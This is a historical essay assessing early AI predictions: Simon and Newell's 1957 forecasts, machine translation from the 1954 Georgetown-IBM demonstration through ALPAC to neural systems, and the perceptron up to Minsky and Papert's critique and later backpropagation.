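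The four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, was important. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois reduced the proof to checking fewer than 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer did in over a thousand hours. The conjecture dated from 1852, and Appel and Haken devised the strategy, so the computer helped with the proof but did not find it. Many mathematicians distrusted a proof that nobody could read in full. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the doubt by writing out the whole argument in a form that a proof-checking program could verify.

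Twenty years after Appel and Haken, a computer did find a proof. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations he had proposed were enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, quotes Argonne National Laboratory's announcement that its software had solved the problem, which had been open for more than 60 years. William McCune's program EQP found the proof in October 1996 after searching for about eight days. People had already shown that deriving one simpler condition would settle the question, but the program found the derivation on its own. The proof was short enough for mathematicians to check by hand.

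As Sullivan noted, the program had not discovered the theorem, because Robbins had posed the question. Simon and Newell's prediction was therefore at best partly fulfilled in 1996, twenty-nine years late.

AI systems went much further in 2025 and 2026, but the evidence for their results varies. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked OpenAI's. The organisers already knew the solutions to these problems, so the systems did not prove new theorems.

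Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, produced a new method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying out the formulas, and people outside the company have done so.

In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program checks every step. The check is strong evidence that the proof is correct, but it cannot show that the formal statement matches the question Erdős intended. In this case the problem was ambiguous, and people had to decide how to read it. The check also cannot show that a theorem is important, which Simon and Newell's prediction required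 it to be. When a company announces a proof without a formal version or an outside review, the result is unconfirmed until mathematicians have checked it.

### Music and psychology

The prediction about music is harder to judge because it depends on critics' opinions. The main evidence that it came true is the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet by Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson. Their program generated notes at random and rejected those that broke rules of composition. Simon played recordings of this piece and of the later *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing. They told him they found the music aesthetically interesting.

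Keeping the composer's identity from the listeners was sensible, but Simon chose a handful of musicians himself, and "interesting" is weaker than "considerable aesthetic value". He had also reported in the 1957 talk that a competent judge found the ILLIAC's music interesting, so by that standard the prediction would have come true before he made it. Without evidence that critics in general accepted computer music by 1967, the prediction does not count as fulfilled.

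Later programs did better at imitation. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach and mistook the one by David Cope's program EMI for the real Bach. But the audience was judging whether the piece sounded authentic, and EMI was copying a style that Bach had created.

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon argued that a psychological theory should predict how well a person does on a given task and explain which processes the person uses. A running program does both, and researchers can compare its steps with those of human subjects. Their General Problem Solver, for example, compares the present situation with the goal and looks for a tool that reduces the difference. If the goal is to reach an airport 20 miles away, it might choose a taxi and then have to solve the smaller problem of getting one.

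Theories in the form of programs became influential. A Lumen Learning psychology textbook lists one of them, ACT-R, a broad theory of human thought, among the best known and most successful formal theories. But the textbook puts formal theories at one end of a range and simple verbal theories at the other. One of its verbal examples is the drive theory of social facilitation, which concerns how the presence of other people affects performance. Robert Zajonc proposed it in 1965, within Simon and Newell's ten years.

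A single example cannot show what form most theories took, and nobody seems to have counted them in 1967. The prediction's second half makes it easier to fulfil, since a verbal theory could qualify by describing how a program for the task would behave. Conversable Economist ends its quotation at "qualitative statements", and this shortened version would cover almost any theory. Even with the full wording, the prediction is very unlikely to have held for most theories in a field that included social, clinical and developmental psychology.

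### Simon's forecast of 1960

Simon's statement that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do" comes from his essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He used the economic principle of comparative advantage to explain which jobs people would have in about 1980. According to this principle, workers should do the tasks at which they are relatively best, even if someone else is better at all of them.

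Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's example in which computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. An hour of computer time replaces a hundred hours of an executive's work if spent on investments, but only ten if spent on grievances. As long as computer time is scarce, a firm should therefore use the computers for investments and leave the grievances to the executives, even though the computers are better at both.

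In the passage around the famous sentence, Simon applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. He expected firms to automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest relative advantage. People would keep their advantage in face-to-face services, in work with rough and irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving. They would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

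The context shows that Simon was not forecasting mass unemployment. He still did not expect it six years later, when he answered the economist Robert Heilbroner in *The New York Review of Books*. Simon (1966) wrote that the world's economic problems were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance", and he called automation a "bogeyman".

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI at all, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many areas. This does not follow, since people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. In Simon's illustration, executives keep the job of handling grievances even though computers can do it ten times faster.

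Other sentences in the essay count against the milder reading. Simon wrote that "much less than twenty-five years" would bring the technical ability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He added that it would be "surprising" if machines did not duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information "within the next decade". He thought replacing the eyes, hands and legs was much further off. His technical forecast was therefore about as bold as the famous quotation suggests, and it failed. In 1970 no machine could solve problems as generally as a person, and by 1980 none could do every kind of work that a person can do.

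Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about jobs have held up remarkably well. Machines took over routine and well-defined tasks, while people moved towards design, management, maintenance and personal service. But this only weakly supports Simon's reasoning. He expected people to keep these jobs because machines, though capable of them, would be more useful elsewhere, whereas in 1980 people kept most of them because machines could not do them at all.

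### Simon's defence and his critics

Critics attacked the ten-year predictions within months. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter on Simon's work, note that both psychologists and mathematicians criticised the talk heavily. One of the mathematicians, Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming, offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism" in his 1958 *Letter to the Editor*: "Never make negative predictions." In their own *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell wrote that Bellman had charged the talk with being "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and they answered each charge. Bellman had a point about the rewards for optimism, but Simon and Newell had given dates, which made it possible to prove them wrong.

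Simon was still defending the predictions at 77. In *OMNI INTERVIEW* (Stewart, 1994), he maintained that all but the chess prediction had come true within ten years, with a possible quibble over the word "most" in the psychology prediction. But his wording had changed since 1957.

| Subject | Wording in 1957 | Simon's wording in 1994 | Position in November 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | "the world's chess champion" | "chess champion of the world" | Failed: the best program played at club level |
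| Mathematics | "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | "a significant mathematical theorem" that a computer proved | Failed: one new lemma, with human help |
| Music | "considerable aesthetic value", in the opinion of critics | "music of aesthetic interest" | Not shown: a few musicians found it interesting |
| Psychology | "most theories", as programs or statements about programs | "most psychological theories", as programs | Very unlikely, but nobody counted |

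The changes made the predictions about mathematics and music easier to fulfil, because the theorem no longer had to be new and critics no longer had to accept the music. Simon's claim of three successes out of four depends on these easier versions. He probably did not intend to mislead anyone, since he was speaking from memory nearly forty years later and also made the prediction about psychology slightly harder by leaving out its second half.

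Simon conceded that he had been wrong about chess "by a factor of four". His excuse was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. Lack of effort may well have delayed the result, but the only condition he attached to the prediction in 1957 concerned the rules of the competition. His correction was a much better forecast than the original. In 1994 no computer had yet beaten a world champion in a match, and forty years after the talk was 1997, when Deep Blue did so.

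When Stewart mentioned AI's disappointing record, Simon called it a myth and pointed to the steady growth in published research. That growth is evidence of activity, but it doesn't show that researchers achieved what they predicted. Simon also complained of a double standard, saying that if someone's computer plays good chess, people ask whether it can play hopscotch.

According to the New York Times (2001) obituary of Simon, his critics answered that computers are limited in what they can achieve and that their work will always be a simulation of human thought. Like Searle's argument, this answer does not affect the ten-year predictions, because they do not depend on whether a program really thinks. Simon's complaint about shifting standards does not apply either, since he and Newell set the standards for these four predictions.

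## Machine translation, from the 1954 demonstration to the 1966 verdict

Nearly four years before Simon's talk in Pittsburgh, a computer in New York translated Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. Over the next twelve years, the demonstration's organiser made a forecast with a date for machine translation, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel claimed there was a limit to what it could do, and a government committee judged its progress.

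### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

The demonstration took place on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters, on the company's 701 computer. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a printer produced one English sentence every six or seven seconds. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the computer translated more than sixty sentences using six rules and a vocabulary of 250 Russian words.

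Leon Dostert, who had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project at Georgetown University. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left wanting to try an experiment instead of more theory. According to *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins's history of the event, Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin chose mostly short statements about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", and about a dozen sentences on general subjects. The dictionary contained only the words, stems and endings that these sentences needed.

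Dostert admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he said that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He seems to have meant technical fields by "functional areas", since he expected to start with a separate dictionary for each. He estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

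Dostert's forecast was narrower and more cautious than those in some newspapers. The *Christian Science Monitor* expected a number of "brains" to be translating all languages within a few years. On the front page of the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Dostert also made a forecast about the slow work of punching cards, telling Ubell (1954) of the *New York Herald Tribune* that machines would read printed Russian automatically in possibly three to five years.

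### How the rules worked

One sentence in the demonstration was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The computer's English version was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius".

The second word, *ugla*, means "of an angle". The dictionary listed it in two parts, the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*. The stem had two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and the tag 121, which made the program check the next entry. If that entry had the tag 221, the program chose the first equivalent, and if it had 222, the second. The ending *-a* had the tag 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending also had the tag 131, which made the program check the previous entry for the tag 23. The tag was not there, so the program translated the ending as "of" and moved it in front of the noun.

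The program chose "angle" based on the Russian word's ending, not because the sentence was about geometry. Garvin had tagged the endings to distinguish this word from *uglya*, "of coal."

Other tags worked only for the chosen sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears", "is" or "constitutes", among other things, but the dictionary gave only "appears" and "constitutes". The program chose between them using a tag on the word before the verb. The name Vladimir had the tag for "appears" because the only chosen sentence with the name before this verb was about him arriving late for work. Given a Russian sentence meaning "Vladimir is a director", the program would have begun its translation with "Vladimir appears".

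The 1954 program did not distinguish nouns from verbs or work out which words belonged together, so adding vocabulary would have helped only with new sentences built like those in the demonstration. Those sentences included no questions or negatives, and no word had more than two English equivalents. When Georgetown later set up a full-scale project, its researchers examined the program's coding for a few months and then abandoned that coding. Soviet researchers, who started work after reading about the demonstration, recorded in their dictionary whether a word was a noun, verb or adjective. According to Hutchins, this made their system much easier to extend to new subjects.

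Dostert called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The comparison was too generous, because the Wrights developed their next aircraft from the one they flew there. The demonstration did bring in money, which was probably one of its main purposes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million later.

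Dostert's later date was January 1959. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary ones. On a lenient reading, the system that Georgetown installed at the Euratom laboratories in Italy in 1963 might count, but it was four years late and produced rough translations from Russian only, whereas the forecast was for several languages. The forecast failed, and so did the one about reading machines, since typists were still entering the Russian text in the mid-1960s.

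### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel was the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, at MIT from 1951, and he convened the 1952 conference that changed Dostert's mind. By 1960 he was at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and thought his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he complained that they were neglecting partly automatic systems, which could already save translators time, while they waited for a machine that needed no human help. By "high quality" he meant comparable to the work of a qualified human translator.

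In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator into French has to choose between them, because the first is a *stylo* and the second a *parc*. English speakers choose the playpen without noticing the ambiguity, because they know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen but fits in a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make this choice.

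Many researchers hoped a program could find the right meaning of a word by looking at more of the surrounding words. Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, argued that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any word in a well-written text. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. John's story does not mention the size of anything, so a program could read all of it without finding the fact it needs.

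A second pair of sentences supports his point. A program that translates "pen" as a writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby would be right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen", although both sentences contain the same words.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked him why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, he argued, because they can infer new ones at once and don't have to store each one in memory. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He accepted that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but knew of no serious proposal for making it do so.

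Bar-Hillel's argument depends on the premise that a machine cannot be given enough general knowledge, and his reasons for that premise are too weak to support his conclusion. The infinite number of facts is not a real obstacle, since a short program for comparing numbers can derive every fact about the chairs. The remaining reason, that nobody in 1960 knew how to build a system with the necessary knowledge, was a good one for expecting no success for some years, but it does not show that no imaginable program would succeed.

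Bar-Hillel varied the strength of his claim. In several places he ruled out fully automatic, high-quality translation only "for the foreseeable future", which is a forecast without an exact date. Elsewhere in the same paper he placed the last few per cent of the work "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that he and a growing minority found it "quite certain" that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. Time's *Science* reported that he had given up on literature earlier because he thought nobody could build the necessary cultural and artistic abilities into a machine.

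Bar-Hillel also made a less famous argument about the amount of work left. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations if most of the words are ambiguous. If a program reduces this to four ambiguous words with three meanings each, only 81 possibilities remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), but those four words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel called it the "80% fallacy" to think the job was almost finished at this point, and expected the last 20 per cent to take many times the effort of the first 80. Hubert Dreyfus later made a similar objection to AI as a whole, under the name "first-step fallacy".

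Bar-Hillel was optimistic about machines working with people. He called commercial, partly mechanised translation of high quality "attainable in the near future" in a section title of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the longer paper to which his argument was an appendix.

### What the ALPAC committee measured

In 1964 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which funded most American machine translation research, obtained an independent review of it. The National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. That same year, a panel of experts at RAND was still predicting when automatic translators would arrive.

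ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning a text in one language into a useful text in another without human translation or editing. It found that nobody had yet done this for ordinary scientific writing, and that no such success was "in immediate prospect".

The committee printed parts of a Russian article on space biology as translated by four systems. One gave the reader several alternatives for many words, such as "onion/bow". Another used capitals for words it could not translate, so "guinea pigs" became "sea SVINKI". The committee also cited a 1965 study in which the American Institutes for Research tested people on documents translated by the Air Force's system. The table compares their results with those of people who read human translations of the same documents.

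| Subject | Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics | Corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences | Raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences | Corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers still understood a good deal of the raw output. But the Air Force was paying about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with human correction, compared with $33 for outside translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used freelance translators, charged only $16 per 1,000 English words. An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, so the real price gap was a little smaller. The agency was also faster. It took 15 days to translate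 50 pages, while the average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's system.

ALPAC also found no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The agency had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 of them in an average month. The whole government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research.

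The committee recommended spending on two things. The first was the study of language with computers, which it wanted the government to support as a science, regardless of any practical benefit to translation. The second was making human translation faster, cheaper and better, partly with machine aids. The committee had been impressed by an agency of the West German armed forces in Mannheim, where a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each text with their German equivalents. In a test there, translators without such a list needed 66 per cent more time on average.

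### Verdict, forecast and objections

ALPAC mainly judged past work, but it also made a forecast. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and thought it "very unlikely" that the situation would change quickly. It left open the possibility that machines would eventually translate, and quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, as convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, though no one could say how soon. The committee thought it wise to continue the work "in the name of science".

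Many people took the 1966 report for a much harsher verdict than it was. Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and that substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years. But he also showed that the decline had begun earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and the one at Harvard in 1964, while Georgetown had received no money since 1963. The University of Texas carried on until 1975. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the bloom was already "off the rose" and that the committee might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

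ALPAC compared the four systems with the sentences of 1954 and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins considered this comparison a major flaw, since Dostert's program could translate only sentences of the kind its designers had picked, while the later systems had to translate unprepared text and two of them were still experimental. He also estimated that American research on machine translation had received $12–13 million, not $20 million, because the larger figure included computer equipment and other work. Both criticisms are fair, but they don't change the fact that the output of the 1960s was poor and expensive.

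The committee was less fair about human correction of machine output. Of 22 translators in its own experiment, eight found correction harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. The main report instead quoted at length a physicist who had disliked it. Some members may also have made up their minds beforehand. Oettinger (1963), a former machine translation researcher who later sat on the committee, had agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

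The most important objection is that ALPAC considered only the needs of the American government, and mostly translation from Russian. It regarded a translation without a definite reader as waste. This made sense when every page cost money, but it left out people who would read a rough translation if it were instant and free, and who later became the main users of machine translation.

### Later systems

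Rule-based translation still found practical uses. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. The Commission's translators often corrected its output. In 1977 a Canadian system called Météo began translating weather forecasts from English into French, with very little correction. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and repeat the same sentence patterns, so a program built for a limited set of sentences could translate them. Météo was close to Dostert's idea of starting with separate technical areas, but it came eighteen years after his deadline and covered only one pair of languages.

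Around 1990, researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and had a computer learn from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. For a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The first factor is the probability of the English sentence, and the second is the probability that someone translating it would write *f*. The program estimated both from the text. In an early test with a small vocabulary, it translated 48 per cent of 73 sentences acceptably. Google began offering free statistical translation in 2006, and it was good enough for many readers who only wanted the gist of a page.

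Statistical systems still relied mostly on short sequences of words, so Bar-Hillel's objection applied to them. In 2016 Google began to replace its system with a neural network that processed whole sentences, and reported about 60 per cent fewer errors on simple, isolated sentences. Two years later Microsoft claimed to have matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the machine and human versions of the same material. The translators had no clear preference when they judged accuracy sentence by sentence, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. Many of the machine's remaining mistakes were visible only in context.

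Large language models take in whole documents. They can translate the story about John's toy box correctly, but this is weak evidence, because the example is famous and their training text probably includes discussions of it. New sentences of the same type are a better test. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French, a translator has to know what "it" refers to, since *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. On WinoGrande, a large collection of such problems in English, people score about 94 per cent, and OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023. The test was already public, so GPT-4's score may be slightly too high, but a program without general knowledge would be right only about half the time.

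The Conference on Machine Translation compares systems every year, and by 2025 its organisers were choosing harder texts because the best systems did too well on easy ones. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most of the language pairs that human judges assessed. Quality is still much lower for languages with little written text to learn from, such as Maasai, which the organisers included that year. Literature is also difficult. Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger found in 2025 that published human translations of literary texts were consistently better than language models' translations, which tended to be more literal.

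ALPAC's forecast has held up well, because no system produced generally useful translations of scientific text without human help for many years after 1966. Its advice is harder to defend, since it gave little weight to uses outside the government. Bar-Hillel was right about the foreseeable future on any ordinary reading of the phrase, because more than fifty years passed before machines came close to professional quality even on news. His stronger claim of 1962, that they never would, was wrong for technical and news texts in the major languages. His doubts about literature have not yet been refuted.

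His claim that good translation requires knowledge of the world that is not in the text has held up. The systems that finally handled sentences like his had picked up a lot of this knowledge. But he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write it down for the machine, entry by entry. A neural network can learn from ordinary text that toy boxes are bigger than pens. His practical advice has also lasted. Translation agencies still employ people to correct machine output where mistakes would have serious consequences, and this work has had an international standard since 2017.

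## The perceptron, from the 1958 claims to the 1969 critique

In July 1958, six months before the latest date Dostert had forecast for machine translation, the United States Navy announced the perceptron, a machine that it expected to translate speech. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed this neural network at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. The Office of Naval Research funded the project and presented it to the press in Washington. Rosenblatt had not built the machine yet, so he simulated it on an IBM 704 computer.

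### The Navy's words and Rosenblatt's

The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the device to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported an unattributed prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes this report and another from the same month, which attributed the claims about faces and translation to Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt thought that printed pages, handwritten letters and spoken commands were within the perceptron's reach, and that translating speech needed "one more step of development", though a difficult one.

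Rosenblatt made similar claims that summer in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, an article for his laboratory's magazine (Rosenblatt, 1958). He wrote that the perceptron could "in principle" read print and script and respond to verbal commands. He put speech translation "one stage beyond the level which now seems attainable", and said the next stage might take two years or ten. He suggested that later perceptrons might also write abstracts of scientific papers, land aircraft or explore space as robot passengers. But he warned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, and he expected no practical applications in the immediate future. The article does not mention walking or consciousness.

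Rosenblatt did talk about consciousness. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as claiming in 1958 that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were "conscious of their existence". *The machine that learned too early* (2026) words the remark slightly differently and includes the qualification "in principle". With that qualification, Rosenblatt was making a claim about what was possible, whereas the Navy said what it expected.

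Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had handled the announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His complaint was fair about the Oklahoma newspaper that called his machine a Frankenstein monster, but he had made the claims about reading and translation himself. He had also opened his article by announcing a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

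### How the perceptron learned

The Mark 1 perceptron, which Rosenblatt's group built in the late 1950s, filled a room. It had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Fixed, mostly random wiring connected the sensors to the association units, each of which could receive signals from up to 40 sensors. Learning changed only the weights of the connections from the association units to the response units. Small motors adjusted these weights by turning electrical controls.

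A response unit worked much like Widrow's ADALINE. It fired if the weighted sum of its inputs, each 1 or 0, reached a threshold θ.

In 1960 Rosenblatt published the learning rule that made the perceptron famous among researchers. If the unit doesn't fire when it should, the trainer adds a small amount to the weight of every active connection. If it fires when it shouldn't, the trainer subtracts that amount. For example, a unit that should fire only when both of its inputs are on might start with two weights of 0.4 and a threshold of 1. With both inputs on, the sum is 0.8, so the unit doesn't fire. Adding 0.2 to each weight raises the sum to 1.2, and the unit fires. One input alone gives 0.6, so the unit now gives the right answer in every case.

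Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, this procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The proof does not apply if no such weights exist.

In the 1958 simulation, the perceptron had learned only to tell whether a square was on the left or the right. After seeing 30 to 40 squares, it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. It compared images by how much they overlapped on the retina, so a square in a new place might have nothing in common with the squares it had seen. As Olazaran points out, it was not recognising squares as squares. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in his 1962 book. He also listed too much dependence on a trainer among the perceptron's faults, so his 1958 promise of a machine that needed no training had been premature.

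### The exclusive-or problem

Exclusive-or is a simple function of two inputs. The output should be 1 if exactly one input is on, and 0 if both or neither are. For a single response unit connected directly to the inputs, each case puts a condition on the weights:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
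| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Because θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so this contradicts the fourth condition. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In one such network, both inputs have a weight of 1 and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The extra unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. One input alone gives a sum of 1, so the output unit fires. Both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

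Researchers knew all this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single layer, and noted that networks with several layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a general method for training the units in the middle. Rosenblatt listed this among fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, and a report he edited (Rosenblatt, 1963) contains a mathematical study of learning in perceptrons with an additional layer.

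### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky, by then at MIT, and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. A single unit connected directly to the inputs cannot compute exclusive-or, and many people remember the book as the proof that no perceptron can. But Rosenblatt's machine could do it if one of its association units received signals from both inputs. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of the retina an association unit would have to receive signals from.

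Minsky and Papert studied parity, the task of deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. With two points, this is exclusive-or. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina, however large it is, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations. They also studied connectedness, the task of deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. For a retina of 100 × 100 points, some units would have to be connected to many hundreds of points.

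Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* gives a particularly simple proof that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is connected if each of its units sees only a small circle of the retina. The proof uses a figure too long for any unit to see both ends. The original figure is in separate pieces. Changing either end joins them, but changing both ends leaves the figure in pieces. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs each change to push the sum above the threshold. Because no unit sees both ends, the effects of the two changes add together and push the sum higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The two ends play the same part as the two inputs in exclusive-or.

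Conventional computer programs can solve both tasks easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, so a model of human perception need not be able to either. He also objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as "the final structure", when its supporters saw it as a "temporary handhold". Neither reply affects the theorems, but the second is a good reason not to apply them to networks with several trainable layers.

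### The "sterile" extension

Minsky and Papert had no theorem about training multilayer networks. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject this judgement, and allowed that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem".

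This claim about the limits of perceptrons had no date, and its accuracy depends on the meaning of "sterile". If Minsky and Papert meant only that the perceptron's learning guarantee would not carry over to networks with several layers, they were largely right. Today's training methods usually work, but no one has a general proof that they will find the best weights, or even good ones. If they meant that research on such networks would produce little of value, which is the ordinary meaning of the word, they were wrong.

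Backpropagation proved them wrong. Paul Werbos described it for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The computer measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples. Olazaran describes the method as a generalisation of the rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published in 1960.

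Small networks trained in this way learned exclusive-or and parity. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert doubted that success on such small problems would carry over to large ones. Their doubt was reasonable at the time, but in 1989 a network at Bell Laboratories learned to read handwritten digits from envelopes, and by the late 1990s similar networks were reading an estimated tenth or more of American cheques.

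In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a photograph-labelling contest. Its five best guesses included the right label for about 85 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 74 per cent for the best rival. Researchers in speech recognition and translation switched to networks with many layers over the next few years. The large language models of 2026 still consist mainly of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and their makers train them by backpropagation.

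### The book and the fall in funding

After 1969 there was little research on neural networks in the United States for more than a decade. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* blames Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for the field's loss of funding, and Minsky claimed in 1981 that it had "put a stop to" papers on perceptrons. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the researchers involved, gives dates that do not fit this account.

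Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to adaptive antennas and filters by about 1966. Widrow told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers and never succeeded. Around the same time, the group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network and began building a robot with symbolic methods. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research at the Office of Naval Research, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. The office could offer about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions but preferred symbolic AI.

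Wider changes in research funding also contributed. American research funding grew more slowly from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military budget required Pentagon-funded research to have a direct military use. Richard O'Brien, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, blamed the amendment for the loss of his grants.

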